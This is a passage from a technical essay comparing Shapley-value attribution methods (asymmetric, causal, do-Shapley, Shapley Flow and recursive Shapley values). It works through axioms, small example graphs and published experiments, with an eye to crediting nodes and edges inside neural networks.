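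Strength depends on all the players, including those outside $T$, so a player who contributes nothing can lower its predecessor's credit. If we change the payoff so that it needs only players 1 and 3, player 2 becomes a dummy but must still follow player 1. Player 3 arrives after player 1 in two of the three permitted orders, so players 1, 2 and 3 get $1/3$, $0$ and $2/3$. If we take player 2 out of the game, players 1 and 3 get $1/2$ each. By contrast, *Quantifying intrinsic causal contributions via structure preserving interventions* (2020) proves that adding a player who never changes the payoff leaves everyone else's ordinary Shapley value unchanged.

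### Asymmetric Shapley values

Frye and colleagues take a model's input features as the players and call the resulting random-order values asymmetric Shapley values. They object to symmetry when features are redundant. If two features determine each other, they carry the same information, so symmetry gives them equal credit. An analyst who knows which one is the cause may prefer to give it all the credit.

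Their "distal" weighting favours root causes. It treats all orders in which known ancestors precede their descendants as equally likely, as Faigle and Kern do, and excludes the rest. A "proximate" weighting puts descendants first and favours immediate causes. Neither weighting requires the complete graph. An analyst who knows only that one feature is an ancestor of the others can put that feature first and leave the rest in random order.

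The payoff of a coalition is the model's average prediction over cases that share the coalition's feature values,

$$v(S) = \mathbb{E}\left[f(\mathbf{X}) \mid \mathbf{X}_S = \mathbf{x}_S\right],$$

less the average prediction over all cases. This avoids impossible combinations, such as a person who has never married but whose relationship is "husband".

The credits depend on the choice of payoff as well as the order. Suppose $X_1$ arrives first in the AND version of the two-route graph. In the flat game, the payoff for $X_1$ alone is 0, so $X_1$ gets 0 and $X_2$ gets 1. But with the payoff above, observing that $X_1$ is 1 tells us that $X_2$ is 1 too, so the payoff for $X_1$ alone is already 1. $X_1$ then gets 1 and $X_2$ gets 0.

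Frye and colleagues tried the method on several datasets, including census data, on which they trained a neural network to predict whether a person earns more than \$50,000. They placed age, sex, native country and race before the other eight features. The network was right about 85% of the time, while 76% of people belonged to the larger class. Sex had a fairly small Shapley value but the largest asymmetric Shapley value, roughly 3% of the accuracy, because it helps to predict marital status, relationship, occupation and working hours. There was no known right answer to check this against, and the result depends on which features the analyst places first.

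Their test on college admissions did have a known answer, because they generated the data. In a "fair" dataset, gender influenced admission only through the choice of department, and 62% of men and 38% of women got in. In an "unfair" one, unrecorded referrals also favoured men, and the rates were 64% and 36%. They placed department before gender, so gender got credit only for what it added once the department was known. This credit vanished in the fair dataset but not in the unfair one. Ordinary Shapley values cannot be used to distinguish the two datasets, since gender generally gets some credit in both.

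In another experiment, a recurrent network classified one-second recordings of brain activity, each with 178 time steps, by whether the patient was having a seizure. With the steps in temporal order, the asymmetric values fell by a factor of about 100 after the first 25 steps, while the ordinary Shapley values varied by less than a factor of 10 over the whole recording. Frye and colleagues also trained separate classifiers on the first $t$ steps for many values of $t$, and their accuracy closely tracked the running total of the asymmetric values.

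The running total works because the contributions telescope. If a group $V$ always arrives last, its total credit is $v(N) - v(N \setminus V)$, which is the loss from leaving the group out. An analyst can therefore choose an order to predict the effect of removing one particular group, but the same credits will not generally predict the effect of removing a group that arrives earlier.

### Causal Shapley values

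Heskes, Claassen and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Shapley Values*, argue that using causal knowledge does not require giving up symmetry. They keep all the orders and define the payoff by intervention:

$$v(S) = \mathbb{E}\left[f(\mathbf{X}) \mid do(\mathbf{X}_S = \mathbf{x}_S)\right],$$

again less the average prediction. The operator $do$, which comes from Judea Pearl's theory of causation, sets a variable by force. Its causes no longer affect it, while everything downstream responds. The causal Shapley value is the ordinary Shapley value of this game, so it satisfies all four axioms for the game.

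When a computational graph has a single background input, the payoff is computed with nodes in the coalition held at their foreground values and sources outside it at their background values. Every other node outside the coalition recomputes its value from its parents. In the message rule of Singal and Michailidis, an absent node instead passes on its background value. In the causal game, setting either head A or head B is enough to change the answer, so each gets $1/2$, the same as when the answer required both.

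Heskes and colleagues also split each marginal contribution into a direct and an indirect effect. When player $i$ joins, we first change only its value and leave the players that are still absent as they were. The resulting change in the prediction is the direct effect. We then let the absent players change in response to the new value, and any further change in the prediction is the indirect effect. The split refines each node's credit but does not assign credit to particular edges.

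They compare the methods on a model that ignores one of its two features, $f(x_1, x_2) = \beta x_2$, where both features have mean zero. In the data, $X_2$ averages $\alpha x_1$ when $X_1 = x_1$, which could have several causal explanations. The table gives $X_1$'s credit as a fraction of $\alpha\beta x_1$, and $X_2$ gets the rest of $\beta x_2$. "Marginal" means absent features keep their ordinary distribution whatever the coalition, "observed" means the payoff conditions on observed values, and "causal" means it uses interventions.

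| Relation between the features | Marginal | Observed, all orders | Observed, ancestors first | Causal, all orders | Causal, ancestors first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $X_1$ causes $X_2$ | 0 | 1/2 | 1 | 1/2 | 1 |
| $X_2$ causes $X_1$ | 0 | 1/2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| a hidden common cause | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | 0 |
| each affects the other | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |

The strongest argument for using interventions comes from the row for a hidden common cause. Changing $X_1$ there would not affect $X_2$ or the prediction, yet both versions of the observed payoff give $X_1$ credit. When $X_1$ causes $X_2$, Heskes and colleagues think either causal version can be reasonable. People tend to credit the root cause when events have a clear order in time, which favours placing ancestors first.

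But placing ancestors first makes the credits discontinuous. Suppose a model computes XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of its two binary inputs is 1, and all four input combinations are equally likely. When the output is 1, each input gets $1/4$. Adding an arrow of zero strength from $X_1$ to $X_2$ changes neither the data nor the model, but the asymmetric credits jump to $0$ for $X_1$ and $1/2$ for $X_2$. Heskes and colleagues conclude that symmetric values are much safer when the causal graph may be wrong. An analyst of a neural network knows the graph but still faces this problem, because almost every earlier head in a transformer has some path to every later head, and many of these paths may have almost no effect.

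Heskes and colleagues also used their method on bike rentals in Washington, D.C., treating season as a possible cause of the weather. Two days in 2012, October 10 and December 3, had almost the same temperature (13 and 13.27 degrees Celsius) and similar predicted rentals (6,117 and 6,241). Marginal Shapley values attributed both predictions mainly to temperature, although 13 degrees is cool for October and warm for December. Asymmetric values gave most of the credit to season, and causal values credited both season and temperature. The example shows how the methods differ but not which explanation is better, and Heskes and colleagues call for user studies to find out what suits practitioners.

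### The do-Shapley axioms

The four Shapley axioms apply to a game that is already defined, so they cannot justify defining it by interventions. *On Measuring Causal Contributions via do-interventions* (Jung, Kasiviswanathan and colleagues, 2022) gives axioms that refer to interventions directly. Let $Y$ be the outcome, with mean zero, and let $\mathbf{v}$ be the values of its possible causes.

- Perfect assignment: the credits sum to $\mathbb{E}[Y \mid do(\mathbf{v})]$.
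- Causal irrelevance: if setting a variable never changes the distribution of $Y$, whichever other variables we have set, its credit is zero.
- Causal symmetry: if setting either of two variables always has the same effect on the distribution of $Y$, whichever others we have set, they get equal credit.
- Causal approximation: the credits of any set of variables should approximate the effect of setting that set. Formally, the credits minimise $\sum_S \omega(S)\left(\mathbb{E}[Y \mid do(\mathbf{v}_S)] - \sum_{i \in S}\phi_i\right)^2$ for some positive weights $\omega(S)$.

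Jung and colleagues prove that only one measure, which they call the do-Shapley value, has all these properties. Its formula is the same as the causal Shapley value's, with $Y$ in place of the model's output. They stress that the axioms do not presuppose any payoff function. This seems slightly overstated, since the causal approximation axiom explicitly includes the interventional payoff and has the same role as linearity in Shapley's theorem.

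The approximation can also be poor. In the OR version of the two-route graph, setting either node alone changes the output by 1, but the credits must sum to 1, so each node's credit of $1/2$ is only half its effect. (The minimum therefore has to range over credits with the correct total. With finite weights and no such restriction, the best fit for this graph would sum to more than 1.)

The difference between $Y$ and the model's output can matter when a model predicts a cause from its effects. *cc-Shapley* (2026) gives an example in which causal Shapley values assign negative relevance to a feature that merely helps the model correct another feature, while do-Shapley values count only causal contributions to $Y$. The two measures are equal for a computational graph whose last node is the output being explained.

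In most applications, the main difficulty is estimating the effects of interventions from observational data. Jung and colleagues built estimators for this and tested them on simulated data from three causal graphs. The variable rankings from their most robust estimator correlated with the true do-Shapley rankings at 1.0, 0.8 and 0.93, while the rankings from Shapley values based on observed data correlated at $-0.28$, $-0.74$ and $0.52$. Do-Shapley is the ground truth in this test, so the results show how well the estimator works and how far the observational method can stray from causal credit, but not whether causal credit is the right thing to want.

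*Practical do-Shapley Explanations with Estimand-Agnostic Causal Inference* (2025) assumes that every combination of values has positive probability. A copying node violates this assumption, because no ordinary run contains $X_1 = 0$ together with $X_2 = 1$. The analyst of a network can impose this combination and run the model, but she has many coalitions to evaluate. *Exactly Computing do-Shapley Values* (2026) reduces the calculation by grouping coalitions into structural equivalence classes. In the chain of copies, for example, once we have set a node, setting any node before it doesn't change the output.

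### Which inputs should get zero?

The model's function ignores an input if changing that input while holding all the others fixed never changes the output. Such an input is always a dummy in the flat game, but it may not be one in a game based on interventions. For example, a model that predicts bike rentals from temperature alone ignores the season, but setting the season changes the temperature, so the season is not a dummy and gets credit.

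Conversely, a node can be a dummy in the causal game even though the function uses it. In the AND version of the two-route graph, this happens to $X_2$. If we have not set $X_1$, setting $X_2$ to 1 leaves the output at 0, and if we have set $X_1$, then $X_2$ is already 1.

Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019) argue in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* that absent features should keep their unconditional distribution. They distinguish a feature in the world from the number the analyst enters into the model. Season affects temperature, but entering a different season into the model does not change the temperature entered. Under their payoff, an input that the function ignores therefore gets zero credit. Their position contradicts the theoretical justification of SHAP, a software package for Shapley explanations, but is consistent with parts of its practice, because SHAP uses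 unconditional expectations as an approximation.

Heskes and colleagues decline to make this distinction. They argue that ignoring the causal links between features gives no credit to root causes with strong indirect effects, such as genetic markers, and that people don't usually assign causes this way. Frye and colleagues likewise want the explanation to include causal structure in the data as well as the model's calculation.

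I think the two sides are mostly answering different questions. If an auditor asks what the algorithm does with its inputs, an input it doesn't use should get zero credit. If a doctor asks which facts about a patient led to a prediction, a gene that acts through a measured symptom should get some credit. Janzing and Blöbaum also co-wrote the do-Shapley paper, which shows that the marginal and do-Shapley values agree when no feature causally affects another.

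Janzing and colleagues' distinction does not apply to internal nodes, because head A influences head B inside the algorithm. Crediting A for its effect through B therefore describes the model's own calculation. The distinction still applies to the input tokens, because changing one token in the prompt does not change the others.

*Null importance* (2026) defines irrelevance differently from both of these. It calls a feature causally null if setting that feature alone to different values leaves the distribution of the outcome unchanged. Either input of an XOR with independent, evenly distributed inputs is causally null, because the other input still makes the output equally likely to be 0 or 1. But once we set the other input, the first one determines the output, so it is not a dummy. Its causal Shapley value is $1/4$ when the output is 1.

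### The two small graphs

In the two-route graph, setting $X_1$ to 1 makes $X_2$ copy it, so $X_1$ alone earns 1 in both versions. Setting only $X_2$ leaves $X_1$ at 0, which earns 0 in the AND version and 1 in the OR version. If $X_1$ must arrive first, it takes the whole credit in both versions. If either may arrive first, the causal credits are

$$\text{AND: } \phi_1 = \tfrac12(1+1) = 1,\ \phi_2 = 0, \qquad \text{OR: } \phi_1 = \phi_2 = \tfrac12(1+0) = \tfrac12.$$

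In the chain of copies, setting any one of $X_1, \dots, X_k$ to 1 is enough to change the output, so the first node in the ordering gets all the credit. That node is always $X_1$ if ancestors must come before their descendants, while averaging over all orders equally gives each node $1/k$ of the credit.

| Method | AND: $X_1$, $X_2$ | OR: $X_1$, $X_2$ | Chain of copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat Shapley value | 1/2, 1/2 | 1/2, 1/2 | all to $X_k$ |
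| Asymmetric Shapley value | 1, 0 | 1, 0 | all to $X_1$ |
| Causal Shapley value | 1, 0 | 1/2, 1/2 | $1/k$ each |

Only the causal values distinguish AND from OR. When we split them into direct and indirect effects, half of $X_1$'s credit is direct and half is indirect in the AND version, while in the OR version its credit of $1/2$ is entirely direct. These parts and the credit of $X_2$ add up to the actual change, unlike Pearl's natural effects, which summed to 0 and 2 on these graphs.

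Neither method reliably predicts the effect of removing a node. If we hold $X_2$ at its background value in the AND version, the output falls from 1 to 0, yet both methods give $X_2$ zero credit. This is because no payoff in the causal game corresponds to removing an intermediate node. When such a node is outside the coalition, it recomputes its value from its parents instead of taking its background value.

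Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Attribution in Directed Acyclic Graphs Using Edge Intervention*, object that an ancestor who always arrives first can never gain from cooperating with its descendants. Wang and colleagues object that causal values give a feature less credit merely because the graph also includes its descendants. The chain shows this second problem, since adding a copying node lowers every other node's credit to $1/(k+1)$, as it does under the Myerson value. The result about adding players who never change the payoff does not apply, because setting a copying node alone produces the full output. All the nodes are interchangeable in this game, so symmetry and efficiency require this equal division.

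Asymmetric values avoid this dilution in a single chain, but not in general. Suppose the output is 1 only if two independent sources, $X_1$ and $Z$, are both 1. Each source gets $1/2$. Now suppose copying nodes between $X_1$ and the output extend this branch to $m$ nodes, including $X_1$. In a random permitted order, $Z$ is equally likely to arrive at any of $m + 1$ positions relative to the branch, and $X_1$ completes the pair only if $Z$ arrives first. So $X_1$ gets $1/(m+1)$ and $Z$ gets $m/(m+1)$. With a single inserted copy, $X_1$'s credit falls from $1/2$ to $1/3$ and $Z$'s rises from $1/2$ to $2/3$.

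An analyst can prevent this by letting all the sources arrive first, in random order, much as Frye and colleagues placed all the known ancestors first in the census experiment. Each source then keeps its credit of $1/2$ however many copies she inserts. But in a network without random noise, a node that arrives after all its ancestors already has its foreground value, so setting it changes nothing. In the census data, age and sex do not fully determine education, so education can still receive credit. In a transformer, the inputs determine every later value, so if they are among the players and ancestors arrive first, every attention head gets zero credit.

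## Shapley Flow: credit to edges that agrees across levels of detail

When nodes are the players, ancestors and descendants have to split the same credit. In the chain of copies, the whole effect passes through every node, but the nodes' credits must sum to one unit. If edges are credited instead, every edge in the chain can receive the full unit, because the credits only have to sum to the total effect across each cut of the graph.

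Wang and colleagues built Shapley Flow on this idea. They developed it for input features linked by a causal graph, but one can also replace the model with its own computational graph. The method needs no derivatives and works with discrete values, so it applies equally well to a network's internal nodes.

### Boundaries and messages

A boundary $\mathcal{B} = (D, F)$ divides the nodes into a data side $D$, which contains the sources, and a model side $F$, which contains the output. Edges may cross the boundary only from $D$ to $F$, and the edges that cross form its cut. If we treat all of $F$ as one black box, the cut edges are its direct inputs.

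Methods that assign credit to nodes rely implicitly on one boundary. In the slippery-pavement example, the flat Shapley value puts the boundary just before the prediction model, so the sprinkler and the wetness get all the credit. Asymmetric values put it just after the season, so the season gets all the credit. Wang and colleagues use this difference to reconcile researchers who accept impossible combinations of inputs with those who reject them. Both groups describe a model correctly, but their models begin at different points in the graph. Shapley Flow covers all boundaries at once, so the analyst does not have to choose one.

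The graph moves from its background values to its foreground values through a series of messages. A message along an edge gives the child the parent's current value; until it arrives, the child uses the parent's background value. A history is a complete, ordered list of these messages. The same edge can appear several times, because a node with two parents may change value twice and pass on each new value. A coalition $S$ is the beginning of a history, and its payoff $\nu_{\mathcal{B}}(S)$ is the output after the messages in $S$.

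### Four axioms and the conservation of flow

Wang and colleagues ask for the following.

- Efficiency: on every boundary, the credits of the edges in the cut sum to $f(\mathbf{x}) - f(\mathbf{x}')$.
- Linearity: the same condition as for the Shapley value.
- Dummy: an edge in the cut gets zero if its message never changes the payoff, whichever permitted coalition it follows.
- Boundary consistency: an edge that two boundaries cross gets the same credit under both.

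Without boundary consistency, an analyst could change the credit given to edges outside a model just by drawing the model's internals in more detail.

Flow conservation follows from efficiency and boundary consistency. To see this, first add a node $s$ that points to all the original sources, so that the graph has a single source. Take any intermediate node $c$ and let $D$ be the set of its ancestors. One boundary has $D$ on its data side, and another has $D$ together with $c$. The cut of the smaller set contains all the edges into $c$. Moving $c$ across the boundary replaces them with the edges out of $c$ and leaves the rest of the cut unchanged. By boundary consistency, the edges that the cuts share have the same total credit $R$ under both, so efficiency gives

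$$\sum_{e \text{ into } c} \phi(e) + R \;=\; f(\mathbf{x}) - f(\mathbf{x}') \;=\; \sum_{e \text{ out of } c} \phi(e) + R.$$

Subtracting $R$ leaves equal credit on the two sides of $c$. The argument does not assume that the graph is linear.

### The depth-first algorithm

Shapley Flow computes its credits with a depth-first search, which follows one path all the way to the output before it tries the next.

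1. Give every node its background value, and start at $s$.
2. On reaching a node, choose an order for its outgoing edges.
3. Follow the first of these edges, update the child with the parent's current value, and continue from the child in the same way.
4. On reaching the output, credit the change in its value to every edge on the path just taken.
5. Go back to the last node with an edge still to try and follow that edge. Stop when the search has taken every path.
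6. Repeat for all possible orders and average the credits.

In a formula, let $\Pi$ be the set of orders in which such a search can take the paths, and let $\tilde{\nu}$ give the output after a list of paths. The credit of a path $p$ is

$$\tilde{\phi}(p) = \frac{1}{|\Pi|} \sum_{\pi \in \Pi} \left[ \tilde{\nu}(\text{paths up to and including } p) - \tilde{\nu}(\text{paths before } p) \right],$$

and the credit of an edge is the sum of the credits of all paths through it.

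In the two-route graph, the only choice is which edge to follow first out of $X_1$. Suppose $Y$ is the AND and the search takes the direct edge first. $Y$ then receives $X_1 = 1$ but still uses the background value of $X_2$, so the output stays at 0. The search returns to $X_1$, sets $X_2$ to 1 and passes this on to $Y$, which changes to 1, so the route through $X_2$ gets the whole unit of credit. If the search goes through $X_2$ first, the direct edge completes the AND and gets the unit instead.

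| Version | Credit if the direct edge goes first | Credit if $X_1 \to X_2$ goes first | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| AND | direct 0, through $X_2$ 1 | direct 1, through $X_2$ 0 | 1/2 each |
| OR | direct 1, through $X_2$ 0 | direct 0, through $X_2$ 1 | 1/2 each |

Each of the three edges therefore gets $1/2$, and the credit into $X_2$ equals the credit out of it. Like the flat Shapley value, Shapley Flow does not distinguish AND from OR. Cutting either route lowers the output by the whole unit in the AND version and leaves it unchanged in the OR version, but the credit is $1/2$ in both. So on these two graphs, edge credits don't show what would happen if a single causal link broke, although Wang and colleagues suggest that they do.

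The chain of copies has only one path, so every edge gets the full credit of 1, however long the chain is. Wang and colleagues ran this check on a chain of four variables where the output changed by $-1.82$. As expected, flat Shapley values gave the whole change to the last variable, and asymmetric values gave it to the first. Shapley values based on observed data gave each variable about $-0.45$, while Shapley Flow showed credit along the entire path.

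Copies also no longer distort the credit of independent sources. If the output needs both $X_1$ and $Z$, the search starts with each equally often, so each gets $1/2$ however many copies follow $X_1$. Wang and colleagues say that Shapley Flow gives sources the same credit as asymmetric Shapley values when the graph models all the dependencies. With several sources, this holds only if the asymmetric method lets all the sources arrive first, because copies otherwise dilute its credits.

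### Why some histories must go

Averaging over every possible history breaks boundary consistency, though it may seem natural because the edges are players. An example in an appendix by Wang and colleagues has four edges, $a$, $b$, $c$ and $d$. The only restriction on their order is that $d$ must transmit before $b$ and $c$, which allows eight histories. A detailed boundary crosses $a$, $b$ and $c$. A coarser one crosses $a$ and $d$, and leaves $b$ and $c$ inside the model.

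The payoff in the example is 1 only after the messages $d, c, a$ or $d, b, a$ arrive in that order, and it returns to 0 when the last message arrives. On the detailed boundary, $a$ raises the payoff in two of the eight histories, so its average contribution is $1/4$. On the coarser boundary, $b$ and $c$ are inside a black box that finishes as soon as it receives $d$. Since $a$ can't arrive between them, the payoff is always 0 and $a$ gets no credit.

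No network has this payoff, because it is 1 after $d, c, a$ but 0 after $a, d, c$, although the messages are the same. But we can reproduce the problem with a majority vote. Let $X_1$ send its value to $Y$ along $a$ and to a copying node $M$ along $d$. $M$ passes the value to $Y$ along two edges, $b$ and $c$, and $Y$ is 1 if at least two of its three messages are 1.

On the detailed boundary, whichever of $a$, $b$ and $c$ transmits second completes the majority. Edge $a$ is second in two of the eight histories, so it again gets $1/4$. On the coarser boundary, $M$ always controls two of the three votes, so $a$ makes no difference and gets zero.

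Shapley Flow solves this by keeping only boundary-consistent histories, the ones that can be expanded into a fully detailed history on which all boundaries agree. Wang and colleagues prove that these are exactly the histories a depth-first search can produce. Once a node has received a message, its new value must travel along all its outgoing edges, and the effects must reach the output, before any other message leaves a node further upstream. In the majority graph, $a$ must therefore transmit either before $d$ or after both $b$ and $c$. Four histories remain, and they give zero credit to $a$ and $1/2$ each to $b$ and $c$.

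The search guarantees consistency because the messages out of any one node form an uninterrupted block. When two boundaries differ only by that node, the credit for any edge further upstream depends only on the block's combined effect, so it is the same whether we count the block as one step or several. We can get from any boundary to any other by moving one node at a time, so the credits agree across all boundaries.

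The majority vote treats its three messages identically, yet their credits are $0$, $1/2$ and $1/2$, so symmetry in its usual sense fails on this boundary. Efficiency and symmetry require a credit of $1/3$ for $a$ on the detailed boundary, while the dummy axiom requires $0$ on the coarser one. So no boundary-consistent rule can satisfy efficiency, symmetry and the dummy axiom on every boundary.

### The uniqueness proof and the missing symmetry axiom

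Wang and colleagues prove that only Shapley Flow satisfies their four axioms. The proof follows the one for the Shapley value, with carrier games in place of unanimity games. For a fixed boundary and an ordered list $O$ of messages that ends with an edge of the cut, the carrier game $\nu^O$ assigns 1 to every coalition that begins with $O$ and 0 to any other.

1. The payoff changes only when the last message in $O$ arrives. All the other edges are dummies and get zero.
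2. By efficiency, the last edge in $O$ gets the entire total.
3. The carrier games are linearly independent, by the same argument as for unanimity games, with a shortest list in place of a smallest set.
4. Every payoff is therefore a weighted sum of carrier games in exactly one way, and linearity determines its credits.
5. Every edge lies in some cut, so this determines the credit of every edge.

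*Game-theoretic Network Centrality* (2018) describes a similar decomposition for ordered coalitions in general. Boundary consistency's only role in the uniqueness argument is to limit which histories are permitted.

In Shapley's proof, symmetry divides the unit in a unanimity game among the members of $T$. In a carrier game, only one edge in the cut is not a dummy, so there is nothing to divide. Wang and colleagues say that their use of ordered histories implicitly assumes symmetry. I think this assumption enters specifically in step 2.

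The difficulty is that a carrier game has no single total. It ends at 1 in the histories that begin with $O$ and at 0 in the others. To cover such payoffs, Wang and colleagues state efficiency in a more general form,

$$\sum_{i \in \text{cut}(\mathcal{B})} \phi(i) = \frac{1}{|\tilde{\mathcal{H}}_{\mathcal{B}}|} \sum_{h \in \tilde{\mathcal{H}}_{\mathcal{B}}} \nu_{\mathcal{B}}(h) - \nu_{\mathcal{B}}([\,]),$$

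where $\tilde{\mathcal{H}}_{\mathcal{B}}$ is the set of boundary-consistent histories and $[\,]$ is the empty list. The last edge in $O$ thus gets the fraction of histories that begin with $O$. For an actual network, every complete history ends at $f(\mathbf{x})$, so the average is $f(\mathbf{x})$ however we weight the histories. For a carrier game, the equal weights determine the credit. This is where the symmetry assumption enters.

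Game theorists had already used an axiom of this kind. *Fast Algorithms for Game-Theoretic Centrality Measures* (2015) describes two extensions of the Shapley value to payoffs that depend on the order of arrival. One of these, Nowak and Radzik's 1994 value, considers only what a player adds by arriving last. Efficiency, the dummy axiom and additivity are enough to determine it. Its efficiency axiom also averages the payoff equally over all orders.

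Sánchez and Bergantiños's value, from 1999, considers every position at which a player could join the list, and it does need an explicit symmetry axiom. The two values differ on a game that assigns 1 to one particular order of all the players and 0 otherwise. Nowak and Radzik's value gives all the credit to the last player in that order. Under Sánchez and Bergantiños's broader definition, nobody is a dummy, because inserting any player at the right position completes the order. The symmetry axiom then requires equal shares for everyone.

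We can test how much the equal weights matter by using a fixed order at each node. Wang and colleagues do not consider this rule. In the AND version, suppose the search always takes the direct edge first. The direct edge gets 0, while $X_1 \to X_2$ and $X_2 \to Y$ each get 1. The rule meets every condition that we can state for actual networks:

- The credits sum to 1 on both cuts.
- Each credit is a difference between two outputs, so the credits are linear in the output.
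- An edge that never changes the output gets zero.
- The search is still depth-first, so the credits agree across boundaries.

The fixed order fails only the general form of efficiency. For example, if a payoff ends at 1 when the direct edge goes first and at 0 otherwise, half of the permitted histories end at 1. The axiom then requires a total of $1/2$, but the fixed order gives 1. No network has such a payoff, because a network's final output doesn't depend on the order of the messages.

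An analyst who cares only about actual networks therefore has many rules to choose from, much as dropping symmetry from Shapley's axioms leaves all the random-order values. In the AND version, the direct edge gets credit equal to the probability that it comes second, which can be anything from 0 to 1. The argument for $1/2$ is that there is no reason to put either edge first. That is reasonable, but it would be clearer as an axiom about a node's outgoing edges than as part of efficiency.

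### More detail and different implementations

Boundary consistency compares different cuts of the same graph, so it does not guarantee that credits stay the same when the analyst changes the graph. They do stay the same if she inserts a copying node into a single edge, because the new node has only one outgoing edge and gives the search no new choice. Each half of the old edge gets that edge's full credit, and no other credit changes.

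Inserting a copying node that takes over several edges can change the credits of both edges and nodes. Without $M$ in the majority graph, $X_1$ sends all three messages itself and each edge gets $1/3$. Putting $M$ back reduces the credit of $a$ to zero, because $b$ and $c$ must then transmit together. Similarly, if each of the three edges has its own copying node, these nodes get $1/3$ each, but routing two of them through $M$ reduces the third node's credit to zero. Shapley Flow therefore has insertion invariance for copies on a single edge, but not for copies that group edges.

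This grouping also explains why, as Wang and colleagues mention, the credits of the edges into the leaves of a tree are Owen values. The Owen value is a variant of the Shapley value for players in groups, and it averages only over orders in which the members of each group arrive together. An analyst chooses such groups when she decides how to draw a transformer as a graph. For instance, she can give a head's output a separate edge to every head in a later layer, or send it to the layer through one shared node.

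Implementation invariance, which requires two networks that compute the same function to give their inputs the same credit, raises a related problem. Wang and colleagues derive it from boundary consistency, because credit upstream of the model should not depend on whether we know the model's internal graph. The invariance holds for the original sources, because the edges from $s$ to the sources form a cut and their credits are the sources' flat Shapley values, which depend only on the function. If the sources are a language model's tokens, each token's credit is the same whichever network computes the function.

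Implementation invariance is not guaranteed for the edges inside the model. Two implementations may have entirely different internal edges, and the credits on those edges reflect the steps each implementation takes. This is an advantage for a circuit analyst, who wants credits that reflect those steps.

But even the credit for an edge outside the model can depend on how the model is implemented if the inputs influence each other. Suppose $X_2$ copies $X_1$, and the model takes both as inputs but always returns $X_1$. One network passes $X_1$ straight to the output and ignores $X_2$, so the edge $X_1 \to X_2$ gets zero. Another network computes the same function by a majority vote in which $X_1$ has two votes, on separate edges, and $X_2$ has one. The search now chooses between three edges out of $X_1$, and $X_1 \to X_2$ gets $1/3$. To avoid this, the analyst has to let each input enter the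 model through a single edge.

### Totals across the graph

Because flow is conserved, credits sum to the total change on each cut, but not over the whole graph. If a node's credit is the sum of the credits on its outgoing edges, then in the two-route graph $X_1$ gets 1 and $X_2$ gets $1/2$, which adds up to $3/2$ for one unit of output. In the chain, $k$ nodes get $k$ units in total. An analyst can compare edges in the same cut as shares of the output, but she cannot rank all the nodes in the graph and treat their credits as percentages.

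Sun and colleagues count this as a failure of efficiency. No rule that conserves flow can avoid it, because each node in the chain must pass on the whole unit. The recursive Shapley value, a later rule that divides credit among the sources and passes it down the graph, has the same kind of total, although its credits can differ from Shapley Flow's. Sun and colleagues also object that only sources can introduce credit. Wang and colleagues partly address this by attaching a separate noise node to each feature.

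Computing time is a more practical problem for large networks. Sampling orders at random avoids having to try them all, and Wang and colleagues used 10,000 samples in their experiments, but each run of the search still has to take every path. In a transformer with 12 layers of 12 heads, counting only the heads, a path goes through one head or none in each layer, which makes $13^{12}$ paths, or about 23 trillion. An analyst would have to group the components or restrict the graph before running the algorithm as it stands.

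### Experiments with linear models and health data

Wang and colleagues first tested Shapley Flow on linear models, for which they could compute the right answers. They used census records of 32,561 people, a nutrition survey of 9,932 people with 18 measurements each, and synthetic data from a random graph with 10 nodes. In the synthetic graph, each possible edge was present with probability $1/2$.

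The paper compares two effects for each feature. The direct effect is the feature's weight in the model times its change in value. The paper's "indirect effect" is the full change in output when an intervention moves the feature from its background to its foreground value. The table gives each method's mean absolute error over all nodes and 1,000 test examples. "Observed" means Shapley values that condition on observed features, which the paper calls on-manifold.

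| Method | Direct: census | Direct: nutrition | Direct: synthetic | Indirect: census | Indirect: nutrition | Indirect: synthetic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat Shapley value | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 1.1 |
| Observed | 0.4 | 1.3 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.9 | 1.5 |
| Asymmetric Shapley value | 0.4 | 1.5 | 1.2 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 1.1 |
| Shapley Flow | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

Wang and colleagues call this a sanity check, and it gives little evidence about which method is best. The other three methods give each feature a single number, which cannot match two different effects. The asymmetric values have no error for indirect effects when only the sources are considered. In a linear graph the order of the messages makes no difference, so one run of the search gives the exact answer. The rule with a fixed order at each node would also have zero error throughout, so the table is not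 evidence for averaging over orders.

The more informative experiment used the nutrition survey and a non-linear model of 100 decision trees that predicted the risk of death. Wang and colleagues compared a 40-year-old with a background person aged 35. According to the flat Shapley value, the extra five years raised the predicted risk by 0.1; according to the asymmetric one, they raised it by 0.16. The observed method gave age a credit of $-0.26$, as if being older lowered the risk, although older people in the data tended to die sooner.

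The mistake comes from orders in which another measurement is added before age. The person had a serum magnesium level of 1.19, and people with that level are older than 40 on average, so the expected age is above 40 after conditioning on magnesium. Setting the age to 40 then lowers it, so the predicted risk falls and age gets negative credit. That credit comes from age's correlation with magnesium, not from an effect of age on the output.

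Shapley Flow separated the direct effect of age from its effect through blood pressure. The sign problem also appeared when a 51-year-old woman was compared with 100 background people whose average age was 50, so it was not just due to an unusual background person. In that comparison, the observed method gave age $+0.23$, while the flat and asymmetric values were $-0.07$ and $-0.08$.

The agreement with asymmetric values is weaker evidence than it seems, because Wang and colleagues had no public implementation of that method and calculated its values from Shapley Flow's own credits for the noise nodes. They also drew the causal graph themselves, based on what they describe as a limited understanding of the relationships, and then fitted the function at each node to data. Later users face the same difficulty when they apply the method to real-world systems, as in *Understanding the European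 energy crisis through structural causal models* (2025). But someone studying a neural network can read both the graph and the functions from the network.

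## The recursive Shapley value and its disagreement with Shapley Flow

Flow conservation alone does not determine the credits. In the AND version of the two-route graph, any division of the unit between the two routes conserves flow, so a method needs another principle to choose one. Shapley Flow treats messages as arriving one after another. In *Flow-based Attribution in Graphical Models*, Singal, Michailidis and Ng (2021) define the recursive Shapley value, which starts with the credit of the sources and works downwards, using an ordinary Shapley value at each node to divide the credit that has reached it. Each method has its own uniqueness theorem. The methods agree on many small graphs, but not on all.

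### A game at every node

The recursive value uses the rule for active and inactive edges from the first section. Let $y(E)$ be the output when $E$ is the set of active edges, and let $s$ again be an extra node with an edge to every source.

1. At $s$, the players are the edges to the sources. A coalition's payoff is the change in output when its edges are active, together with every edge further down. The credits are therefore the sources' flat Shapley values.
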